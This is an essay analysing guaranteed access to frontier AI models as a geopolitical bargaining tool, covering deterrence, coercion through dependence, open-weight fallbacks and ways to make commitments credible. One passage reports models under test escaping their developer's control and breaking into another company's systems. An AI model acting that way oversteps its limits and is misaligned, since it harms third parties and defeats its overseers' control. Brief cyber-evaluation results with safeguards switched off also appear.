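Guaranteed access does little about weapons that the leader has designed with unreleased models. Suppose American researchers use an unreleased model to design a much better missile defence in 2028, and the developer gives China the same model in 2029. The United States would still have the missile defence and a year's head start on whatever comes next. Patell and Guest raise a similar problem with guarantees about what AI systems can do. Inventions made with AI can be dangerous without further help from the AI.

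Arms control would address this fear more directly. Belfield thinks adversaries are unlikely to be invited into the allied AI project he proposes, so the project would have to reassure them through commitments they could check. It could share information and accept inspections, as nuclear powers have done under arms-control treaties. Remote monitoring could use cryptography to prove that a claim about an AI system was true without revealing the system. China would learn something about American military intentions from such monitoring, but not from a working subscription to an American model.

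### Sharing defensive models with a rival

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a newsletter essay on using the benefits of AI as a bargaining tool, proposes giving competitors limited access. The United States could share narrow models that are more useful for defence than for attack. In return, the competitor would credibly commit to stopping certain high-risk AI development and not stealing the weights of American models.

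The model above gives one reason to favor this idea. A Chinese hospital that used an American model only to repair its software would keep the repairs after a cut-off, and it would not have rebuilt its daily work around the model. D would therefore be low, and if D were zero, a 25% chance of the guarantee lasting would be enough. This kind of sharing requires much less trust than a hosted service that runs a whole government.

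Guaranteed access to a hosted model would still require trust in the country hosting it. A hosted model can't check a bank's software for flaws without seeing the code, so a Chinese bank would have to send its code to American machines. It would have to worry that American intelligence agencies might get a list of its weaknesses, and it might also suspect that some flaws had been deliberately left out of the model's results.

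Such suspicions have a history. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. China would probably want to run a defensive model privately on its own machines. The supplier would then be less able to see whether China was using it for attacks. It is also unclear how narrow a model that finds software flaws can be.

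The United States probably would not offer a rival anything that matters. Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed even by the request for Mythos in Singapore, according to Telecomlive. Better Chinese defences would also close flaws that American agencies might want to exploit.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes *benefit-sharing*, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from *power-sharing*, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. The distinction is blurry, but the essay focuses on benefits that probably would not end the United States' lead. Its options include models one to three generations old and hosted access that the supplier could end at any time. Washington could plausibly agree to these, but they would do little to reassure a rival that fears the lead itself, because they are chosen to preserve it. The essay accepts that persuading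 China to stop developing extremely advanced AI would probably require sharing power.

China is becoming more protective of its own models too. The Straits Times reports that China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. If both governments treat their best models as national assets, a deal to exchange access will be harder to reach.

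A modest offer could still be worthwhile. The United States and China use much of the same open-source software, so American developers could repair flaws in it and publish the fixes without giving China a model. The United States could also provide an older defensive model for a fixed period. Neither offer would end China's fear of American weapons, but each would reduce the damage from criminals or from an accident that one government might mistake for an attack by the other.

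### When partial reassurance might be enough

The pessimistic case is very strong if the rival is certain about the future. Suppose China were sure that the United States would soon be able to dominate it and would do so, and that China would lose 140 as a result. Even access worth 40 and certain to last would reduce the loss only to 100, far more than the 60 China would lose by taking preventive action. The United States would instead have to make domination much harder or impossible, and Patell and Guest consider the ways of doing that speculative.

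But Chinese leaders cannot be certain of all this, and uncertainty means they need less reassurance. In Patell and Guest's calculation, a rival refrains from war only if it puts the chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive at c/V<sub>B</sub> or less, where c is what the rival would lose from war and V<sub>B</sub> is what it would lose from domination. If c is 60 and V<sub>B</sub> is 140, the rival refrains as long as it puts that chance at about 43% or less.

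Access matters most when the rival is close to this limit. If China sees a 50% chance of losing 140, its expected loss is 70, as in the earlier example, and access prevents conflict only if q is above 50%. If other measures reduce the chance of domination to 45%, the expected loss falls to 63, and q only has to be above 38%. If they reduce the chance of domination to 42%, China would wait even without access. A crisis hotline, some inspections and a limited access agreement might therefore prevent conflict together even if none of them would be enough alone.

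Uncertainty may not last, though. Powell describes how Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure of his aims, then went to war once it grew more confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. More evidence about AI could similarly frighten China. If a shared American model were far better than anything Chinese companies had made, a few weeks of using it might convince Chinese officials that the gap was larger than they had thought.

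The guarantee might not have to be permanent. If China expected to develop comparable models within five years, it would need access only until then. This favours a fixed-term agreement over a vague promise of permanent partnership, because Chinese officials might believe Washington would keep its word for five years even if they would not believe a thirty-year promise. But a fixed term works only if China expects to catch up. If China expected to be further behind after five years, it would fear the end of the agreement most.

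## Whether access creates dependence that can be used for coercion

A country like Brazil has more reason to worry about what the United States might ask for once Brazilian hospitals and tax offices rely on American models, while China would mainly worry about what the United States could do with those models itself. There is no public evidence that the United States demanded anything from a foreign government during the June 2026 cut-off. The case for expecting coercion therefore rests on theories of economic power and on what suppliers of other goods and services have done.

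### From trade to network hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both countries gain from trading with each other, and either can interrupt the trade. If an interruption would badly hurt one country and barely affect the other, the less affected one can ask for political favours in return for continuing to trade. Hirschman was thinking of Germany in the 1930s, which had become the main customer of several small countries in south-eastern Europe. Each of them accounted for only a tiny part of German trade.

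The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions on modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economy's size would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Frontier AI could give the United States a new source of influence.

Hirschman later had doubts. *Beyond asymmetry* (online 2009, first published in 1978) pointed out that a small country gives much more attention to the relationship than a large one does, so it may work harder to escape it than the large one works to preserve it. The events of June 2026 fit this argument quite well, since Washington seems hardly to have thought about allied users, while allied leaders immediately began discussing alternatives.

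In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Companies tend to route their payments and data through a few hubs because it is cheaper, and most of the hubs are in the United States or other rich countries. A state that controls a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or shut others out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Hosted AI could allow both. If Brazilian trade negotiators drafted their positions with an American model, American agencies might be able to read the drafts and switch off the model.

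A state can use a hub on its territory for coercion only if it has laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that the United States could use its banks to shut foreigners out of global finance, but lacked the institutions to make its internet companies do the same. The June 2026 order suggests that export-control law may fill that gap for AI, if the courts accept it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the order as a chokepoint closing.

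Switching AI models takes less coordination than switching payment networks, which helps recipients. A hospital can change its AI model without asking any other hospital to change, but a bank can't easily leave the main payment network on its own, because it still has to reach all the banks that use it.

### A formal model of coercion

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a mathematical model. Foreign governments move first. They decide how far their companies may rely on a dominant state's services, and whether to subsidise a domestic alternative. The dominant state then tells each foreign company to accept its demands or lose access. A company accepts if

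V − T ≥ V°,

where V is what it earns with access, V° is what it earns without access, and T is what the demands cost it. The most that the dominant state can extract is therefore V − V°. It can increase its power by making its own services better or by making the alternatives worse.

Suppose American models are worth 100 a year to Brazil. Alternatives under Brazilian control would be worth 70 if Brazil built its services around them, but only 50 if it neglected them. Once Brazil relies on American models, the United States can extract up to 50 and leave Brazil with 50. Brazil would have done better to avoid American models from the start and keep 70.

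In the simplest version of the model, every country reasons this way and blocks the dominant state's services completely. They lose the benefits of sharing one large system, and the dominant state loses its power because nobody depends on it. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome stark. In their more general version, countries move away from whatever the dominant state controls, but not necessarily completely.

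A dominant state can therefore gain by limiting its own coercion. If the United States could commit to taking no more than 10, Brazil would use American models and keep 90, and the United States would get 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which the dominant state and its customers both do better if the state commits to taking a small enough share. They suggest that states can make this commitment through international organisations such as the World Trade Organization.

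This is a good argument that an access guarantee could serve the supplier's own interest. But the model assumes that the dominant state can commit itself. The United States would be most tempted to break a promise to Brazil after Brazil had let its alternatives decay.

In the model, a supplier's power also rises steeply as it approaches complete control. Suppose an industry can substitute one supplier's services for another's fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 5. In the standard formula for this kind of production, losing a supplier with a share s of the industry's spending multiplies its costs by (1 − s)^(−1/4). Costs rise by 111% if the share is 95%, by 61% if it is 85%, and by 41% if it is 75%. A country starting at 95% would therefore gain much more protection from moving the first tenth of its spending elsewhere than from moving the next tenth.

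Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its partners often control more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that a country uses. For AI, the share depends on the measure. The United States has perhaps three-quarters of the world's compute, but nearly all of the strongest models for finding software flaws. It may therefore have much more power over a country's cyber-defenders than over a tax office that could use almost any recent model.

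A dominant state can also put pressure on companies instead of governments. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains that this is attractive because a company considers only its own cost of complying, which may be far less than its compliance is worth to the dominant state. Washington might order an American developer to require a Brazilian bank to stop using Chinese chips. The bank might agree because the change cost it little, even if Brazil as a whole needed a second source of chips.

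### When a supplier has leverage

Leverage is greatest when a cut-off would hurt the recipient a lot and the supplier very little. The recipient must also have few good alternatives or need a long time to switch to them, and it must believe that the supplier would carry out the threat.

Suppose frontier access is worth 100 a year to Brazil and its best fallback model is worth 70. If access is cut off and switching takes six months, during which nothing works, Brazil gets only half a year of the fallback, worth 35, so it loses 65 in the first year. If it has kept the fallback ready to take over at once, it loses only 30.

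| Yearly value of the fallback | Loss if switching takes six months | Loss if switching takes one month | Loss if the fallback is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 54 | 50 |
| 70 | 65 | 36 | 30 |
| 90 | 55 | 18 | 10 |

A better fallback helps a country little if it can't switch quickly. If the fallback's value rises from 70 to 90 but switching still takes six months, Brazil's first-year loss falls only from 65 to 55. Preparing the original fallback, valued at 70, in advance would reduce the loss to 30.

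Keeping a second model ready costs money, because engineers have to test it and keep hardware available for it. If this costs 10 a year and reduces the loss in the first year of a cut-off from 65 to 30, it pays for itself only when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 29%. Few countries would put the chance that high, but the calculation leaves out the effect on bargaining. A supplier that can threaten a loss of 65 can demand more than one that can threaten a loss of 30, even if it never cuts anyone off.

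A supplier that cuts off access may lose little while compute is scarce. If an American developer stopped serving Brazil, it could probably sell the same computing time to another customer within weeks. It would lose more once the industry had spare capacity. Some recipients can also retaliate, for instance by withholding equipment that chipmakers need.

Threats also have to be in proportion to the dispute to be believable. Brazil might not believe that Washington would cut off the AI its hospitals use over a tax on American companies, but it might well believe that Washington would delay the next model by three months. A delay would harm fewer people, and Washington could more easily deny that it was deliberate. A supplier may therefore get more from a series of small threats than from one large one.

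### How good the fallback is in late 2026

The best fallback for most countries is an open-weight model. On most measures, open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones during 2026. Epoch AI (2026) found in May that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. That month, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

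The gap in cyber capabilities has narrowed, but it may still be larger than the general gap. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That estimate covered narrow tasks, and the gap was somewhat longer for extended attacks on simulated networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

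Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of about four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers may train their models to do well on public tests, so a government choosing a fallback should test it on its own private tasks.

Measuring the lag in months can also understate what a country would lose. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on one index in June. GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's new Fable 5 scored 60. A Brazilian office that lost Fable 5 and switched to GLM-5.2 would have dropped nine points, despite the lag of only 3.4 months.

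Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). It also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, in a broader text comparison and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and office tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

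The British and American institutes' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyber-attacks than the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two of the tests. In one, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models took full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In the other, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the full difference.

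How much these gaps matter depends on what share of AI's uses need the best model, which nobody seems to have measured well. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive security work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need a frontier model. Even Abecassis and colleagues, who want mid-sized states to build their own frontier models, accept that open models may be good enough for many commercial uses.

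How much Brazil would lose in a cut-off depends heavily on how much of the value it gets from frontier access comes from routine work. As a rough example, suppose half comes from routine work that an open model does equally well, and half from demanding work that the open model does only 40% as well. The fallback then provides 70% of the original value (50% plus 20%). If routine work accounts for 90% of the value instead, the fallback provides 94%, and Brazil would lose only 6% if it were ready to use it. The view that good-enough models suffice is therefore convincing for most of a government's work, but much less so for the security of its banks and power grid.

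### Dependence on Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a country such as Brazil that uses them in case the United States cuts off its access relies partly on China instead. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing new versions, and its officials have already discussed limits on foreign access. China's leverage would grow slowly as Brazil's copy became outdated, which would give Brazil time to look for another source.

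The American government might also interfere with the fallback. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 start-up founders and companies asked the government to regulate dangerous uses instead of the publication of models. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need open models as capable as those that attackers use. Two of the leading closed-model developers lobbied for restrictions, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

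A Brazilian agency that used an American model and rented Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from an American cloud company could lose both if Washington cut off the American model and barred American cloud companies from hosting Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own lawful copies of the weights and the machines to run them. The machines are an obstacle because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing them would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, or at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each, and most such chips are American designs.

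Open models also carry security risks. A government can inspect the weights but still cannot rule out hidden weaknesses, and anyone can remove the safeguards. These risks may be acceptable for a hospital's records if the model runs on a closed network, but a defence ministry would probably want a model from a different source.

### National models and a joint project

A mid-sized state could instead train its own model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. A determined state can build an older model for much less. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million dollars, and the machines to run such models for essential services cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

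Most national programmes still depend on the United States. The think tank CNAS, whose index Woodward and Rogoyski use, found that about 70% of the projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American. A national data centre that runs on American chips would still need American chips to replace them.

Abecassis and colleagues say individual states must choose between *dependency* on American or Chinese systems and *weakness* without them. They want mid-sized states to escape this choice by pooling their chips, data and researchers to build frontier models together. They estimate that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computing cluster for it about $20.6 billion. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes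 people who moved to American companies long ago and might not return.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey renewed the case in *Access is Not Safety* after the June cut-off. They think newer methods of *distributed training*, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model, would help Europe pool its machines. But Europe has about a tenth as much AI compute as the United States, and nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these methods on the largest models. A joint project would also need chips, most of which would have to come from the United States.

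Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost much higher, at about $500 billion over four years. His estimate includes everything needed to keep up with the frontier:

- About three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them would cost $275 billion to $300 billion.
- Salaries, including the price of luring researchers away from American companies, would cost about $65 billion.
- Another $80 billion would go on measures to keep voters and industries on side, such as cheaper electricity, which he frankly calls a package of bribes.

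The rest would pay for existing AI companies, rented computers, energy and access to foreign coding models until the project had its own. Abecassis and colleagues give prices only for one training run and one cluster, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American protection. The project would cost $125 billion a year, roughly 0.5% of the likely members' combined economic output. That would be a bargain if losing frontier AI threatened their independence, but very expensive insurance if the best fallback gave them most of the same benefits.

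Leicht says readers can take his proposal as a plan or as proof that it will never happen. He still thinks the best option is to manage dependence through access deals and American investment. He dismisses the cheaper alternative of a *fast follower*, a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that a fast follower wouldn't help if the United States kept frontier AI to itself, and that importing American models would be cheaper if it didn't.

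This argument leaves out how a fast follower strengthens a country's bargaining position. In the example above, a ready fallback worth 70 cuts the first-year loss from 65 to 30, so Washington can demand less. This holds even if the country keeps importing American models and never needs the fallback. Leicht accepts that followers reduce American leverage a little. His argument is stronger for cyber-defence.

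### How threatened cut-offs have worked

The Chinese company ZTE, which makes phones and network equipment, relied heavily on American chips and software. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years, saying it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks, ZTE stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance officers chosen by the US government. The ban ended in July.

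ZTE had few alternatives and no time to develop any, while the American economy could easily absorb the lost sales. The United States also demanded large concessions that the company could meet, and lifted the ban once it agreed to them. But the ban gave China, a much bigger customer than ZTE, a reason to buy elsewhere. Farrell and Newman report that it seems to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips and try to build up its own industry.

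Russia put similar pressure on governments. In 2021 it supplied more than 40% of the European Union's pipeline gas imports. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it demanded payment in roubles and cut off buyers that refused, beginning with Poland and Bulgaria that April. By September it had stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany. Gas prices reached record levels, and European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and companies.

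Russia got a small concession when some gas companies accepted the new payment arrangements, but it failed to get the large one it wanted, as the European Union went on supporting Ukraine. Leicht notes that Germany built terminals for shipped gas within ten months. By 2023, Russia's share of the Union's pipeline gas imports had fallen to about 8%.

An AI supplier might be in a stronger position than Russia was as Europe's gas supplier. Europe could buy gas from Norway, Qatar or the United States, but only a few companies make frontier models. A developer that cuts off a country can also quickly sell the computing time to someone else, whereas Russia could not easily redirect gas from pipelines that ran to Europe. But a country that loses access can download an open-weight model in a day, while Germany took most of a year to build a terminal to import gas.

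The closest AI example is an offer rather than a threat. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips and a framework for a huge data-centre campus. The Emirates gained a lot and may have thought the bargain fair. But a government that can attach such conditions to one generation of chips can ask for more when the customer needs the next.

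Two cut-offs are too few to show how often threats succeed, and historians may never hear about threats that worked quietly. Still, states can't safely assume that a supplier with leverage over AI wouldn't use it. The two cases suggest that demands for money or compliance are more likely to work than demands that a government abandon a major policy.

### Why a state might accept access anyway

A supplier may lose customers by threatening to cut them off, and sometimes merely by being able to. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. China also built one, and Russia revived an older one.

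That should make a far-sighted supplier cautious, but the restraint is weaker than it looks because alternatives take years to build. Galileo did not begin offering services until 2016, and Europeans relied on GPS in the meantime. An American president with two years left in office might accept a concession from Brazil today even if it meant losing Brazilian customers in 2035. The companies that would lose the revenue have more reason to object, but the June order showed that the government can overrule them.

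Refusing access also has a downside. In the switching example, Brazil would get 70 every year if it avoided American models. If it used them and spent 10 a year on keeping the fallback ready, it would get 90 in a normal year and 60 in a year with a cut-off. Using the American models would be better unless Brazil expected a cut-off in more than two years out of three. Without a ready fallback, using them would still be better unless the yearly chance of a cut-off was above about 46%.

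These figures exclude any concessions Brazil might make to avoid a cut-off. If Washington demanded concessions worth 20 a year, Brazil would be left with 70 even with a ready fallback, no more than if it had refused access. The comparison also treats the fallback's value as fixed. If Brazilian engineers stopped working on alternatives because they were using American models, the fallback might be worth only 50 after a few years. A state can therefore accept access fairly safely if it keeps funding the fallback while access is uninterrupted, even though its finance ministry will want to cut that funding.

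Leverage can also serve aims that both sides share. The United States used the threat of cutting off nuclear fuel to help stop Taiwan's weapons programme, and an AI supplier could threaten to cut off a state that let criminals use its models to attack hospitals. Other recipients might welcome that threat, since they would be among the victims. They could trust the supplier's purpose more easily if rules agreed in advance limited cut-offs to such cases, so that the supplier could not use them to demand, for example, lower taxes on American companies.

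But the recipient gains no such leverage over the supplier. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of models it was testing, and they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A recipient state could not have used its access agreement to make OpenAI test more carefully. Access gives mid-sized states no say over how a developer trains and tests a system, which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey see as a reason for those states to build their own models. A fairer agreement would also bind the supplier to safety rules, though a recipient such as Brazil would still need some way to make an American company follow them.

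## Making withdrawal costly for the supplier

Brazil would have more reason to trust an American promise of access if the United States stood to lose something by breaking it. Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure treaties, and Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade. He observed that credible commitments, like credible threats, tend to involve irreversible, specialised investments, but that both sides make commitments to protect a relationship, whereas one side makes a threat to gain an advantage.

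Suppose a manufacturer must buy equipment that is useful for only one customer, who might later cancel. If the customer deposits something worth as much as the equipment and forfeits it by cancelling, the manufacturer can safely invest. With AI, the customer makes the specialised investment. If Brazil rebuilds its tax offices around American models, for example, the United States should provide the deposit and forfeit it if it withdraws access. Brazil could deposit something too, such as a sum it would lose if it let others copy a model.

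A good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it and nearly useless to the side that holds it, since a holder that values it may be tempted to claim a breach and keep it. For an access guarantee, the loss also has to fall on whoever orders the cut-off, which in June 2026 was the Commerce Department, not Anthropic. The loss has to come quickly and stay large enough to matter even if AI makes the United States much richer and stronger, which is the power-shift problem again.

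The June order provoked a backlash, although nobody had arranged a penalty in advance. Politicians from France's Gabriel Attal to the Netherlands' Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). In July, Ireland postponed a Microsoft contract worth about €1 billion during a debate about its dependence on American suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Ирландия приостановила тендер с Microsoft на €1 млрд* (2026). But the order had already ended by then, and Microsoft had nothing to do with it, so delays like this will not do much to deter a government from withdrawing access.

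### What a company can promise in law

In April 2025, Microsoft said that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available", including lawsuits. A year later, *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reported that this promise was now legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

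A private bank or a city hospital is not a party to the contracts that contain Microsoft's promise. An order to stop serving one ministry, or to withdraw one AI model, might not count as suspending cloud operations in Europe. Microsoft also promised only to fight an order, not to keep the service running in the meantime. Its separate privacy pledge includes compensation for customers if it discloses their data in breach of EU law, but the 2025 announcement mentions no compensation for a suspension.

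Microsoft would probably sue if ordered to suspend services. It sued the Obama administration four times and won a Supreme Court case over the rights of immigrant employees during President Trump's first term. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would turn to backup arrangements if it were losing, Fortune reported. Microsoft promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services. In November 2025, the German software company SAP agreed to keep Microsoft services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud in emergencies, including sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).

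These backups could be worth more to a ministry than the lawsuit, because they are meant for use if Microsoft loses. However, the announcement mentions code but not the weights of any AI model. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since started offering AI tools that run on customers' own hardware.

The pledge seems not to have been publicly tested. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes the nearest cases, which suggest that a company may stop service before anyone orders it to. In spring 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the email of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Smith replied that Microsoft had never suspended its services to the court. In July the EU imposed sanctions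 on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services just before a hearing.

There is no public evidence that the EU ordered Microsoft to cut Nayara off. Under EU guidance, services can count as resources that companies must not provide to a sanctioned business, so stopping without waiting for an order was the cautious choice. Adobe did much the same in Venezuela in 2019, when it announced a shutdown to comply with an American order and then obtained a licence within weeks. A supplier's promise to contest orders therefore does not help a customer if the supplier withdraws service without receiving one.

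A company also cannot promise to disobey its own government. The American order imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court applies "notwithstanding any contract entered into" before its date (GovInfo). Export controls are harder to challenge than most federal decisions because their statute exempts them from the general law on court review of agency actions (GovInfo). A company could still argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have to comply during the case or risk criminal penalties. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company, notes that Smith did not say what would happen if the administration ignored a court ruling.

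European officials seem to have understood that the decision lay with Washington. After the June cut-off, Brussels held talks with the White House about access to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). RUSI thinks the struggle between Washington and the AI companies makes it nearly impossible for Europe to expect consistent commitments from those companies.

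Congress could make a stronger promise than Microsoft. A statute could require the government to give 90 days' notice or get a judge's approval before cutting off an ally, so a letter on a Friday afternoon would not be enough. A later Congress could repeal the statute, and India's 1963 fuel agreement did not survive a change in American law. But repeal takes votes in both chambers, which gives allies and companies time to object. The statute would also need a tightly worded exception for emergencies.

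A treaty could go further and require the United States to pay compensation, which would put the loss on the government that ordered the cut-off. But payment might take years, if Washington paid at all, and a fixed sum would matter less as the American economy grew.

### Trading electricity for access

Leicht proposes putting American companies' money at risk. A country would offer them cheap, or at least sufficient, electricity for data centres on its territory, and in return they would sign contracts guaranteeing it access to frontier AI. If they broke the contracts, the country could turn off the power, leaving them with expensive, idle data centres. If Washington ordered them to cut off the country's access to AI, Leicht expects that technology companies would lobby angrily to protect their investments abroad.

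Many assets that could serve as hostages already exist. Microsoft says it invests tens of billions of dollars a year in European data centres, which it notes "aren't on wheels". But companies normally build data centres without agreeing that the electricity supply will depend on the host country's continued access to frontier models.

The loss would be immediate, and especially severe while compute is scarce, because a developer could not resell computing time on chips that had no power.

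The main weakness is that the loss falls on companies and influences the government only if they lobby successfully. In June 2026 the US government kept its order in place for more than two weeks even though Anthropic had shut down its newest models for Americans too. The company that suffers may also not be the one that withdrew the model. If Anthropic's model ran in an Amazon data centre, Brazil would be punishing Amazon for a withdrawal that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to make.

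Turning off the power would also hurt Brazil, which would lose jobs, tax revenue and payments for electricity. If its own hospitals used the data centre for other services, the shutdown would add to the damage from the cut-off. American officials would know this and might not believe the threat. Brazil could make the threat more believable by keeping its public services elsewhere, or by turning off only the machines that serve customers abroad.

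The companies would worry that Brazil might cut the power for some other reason, such as to demand higher taxes once the data centre was built. Leicht accepts that the incentives would have to match this risk. If investors saw a 5% chance each year of losing a $10 billion data centre, they would want about $500 million a year in cheaper electricity or other benefits. Brazil would be paying that to protect itself against losing access to AI, which might never happen.

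The assets at stake also lose value as the chips age, so a company that stopped investing would soon have much less to lose. Leicht's approach therefore works best in a country where American companies want to keep expanding.

### Controlling what chipmakers need

Some countries make things that the American AI industry cannot easily replace. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on leading chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the specialised chemicals. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that occupying such a bottleneck creates "some minimal mutual dependency".

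The Stanford FSI memo from the workshop with Carnegie concludes that where a country does not trust the United States, American assurances matter less than mutual leverage. That leverage could come from minerals, cheap energy, a market too large for suppliers to ignore, or valuable local data. But the memo warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

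China's restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2025 partly support this warning. In April China began requiring licences to export several of the metals, and manufacturers abroad soon ran short. Washington relaxed some of its own export controls that summer, and the Pentagon invested in an American rare-earth mining company. But mines and refineries take years to build. In October China announced wider controls and obtained further concessions in return for suspending them. Leverage may therefore last about as long as it takes customers to build a substitute.

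How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on which input is withheld. If the Netherlands stopped exporting new lithography machines, the ones already in Taiwan would keep working, and American developers might notice little for a year or more. Withholding repairs and spare parts would have an effect sooner. A memory embargo would act faster still, since every new AI chip needs memory, although the United States would still have Micron, one of the three main makers.

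A shortage of chips would worry the US government more directly than a data centre going offline in Brazil, because it treats the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. The leverage could grow for a while as the industry needed more chips. Over a longer period, the United States might learn to make the missing parts itself, perhaps with the help of AI. According to Reed's summary of the interview, it would have an incentive to do so and would hold more leverage in the meantime.

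Retaliation is the more immediate problem. Leicht told Reed that if allies tried to build their own frontier model, Washington might respond with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, and that Europeans are especially exposed because of Ukraine. Washington could respond to a lithography embargo the same way. The Dutch government might then decide that losing access to a model did not justify risking its defence.

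### American chips under foreign control

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, while still using them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest designed this arrangement to convince a rival that the United States would not threaten the rival's survival, but it could also support a guarantee of access.

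Patell and Guest see three difficulties. One is deciding when the pledge should end. If the United States got its property back on a fixed date, it could keep its promise until then and break it the next day. Chips largely avoid this problem, because the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them. For other assets, the parties could set a return date well after American AI had reached some agreed level, which would give other states time to catch up or negotiate.

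The size of the pledge is also hard to set. American politicians would reject a very large one, and a small one would not deter a government that expected to gain a lot from withdrawing access. Patell and Guest consider increasing the pledge as the American economy grows, or pledging things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips are a poor choice in this respect because newer ones make them obsolete.

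Finally, a much stronger United States might take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed a breach, so the United States would have to act against the host and the victim at the same time. Force seems far-fetched in a dispute with Brazil over access, and the United States would be more likely to stop sending spare parts or have the chips disabled remotely.

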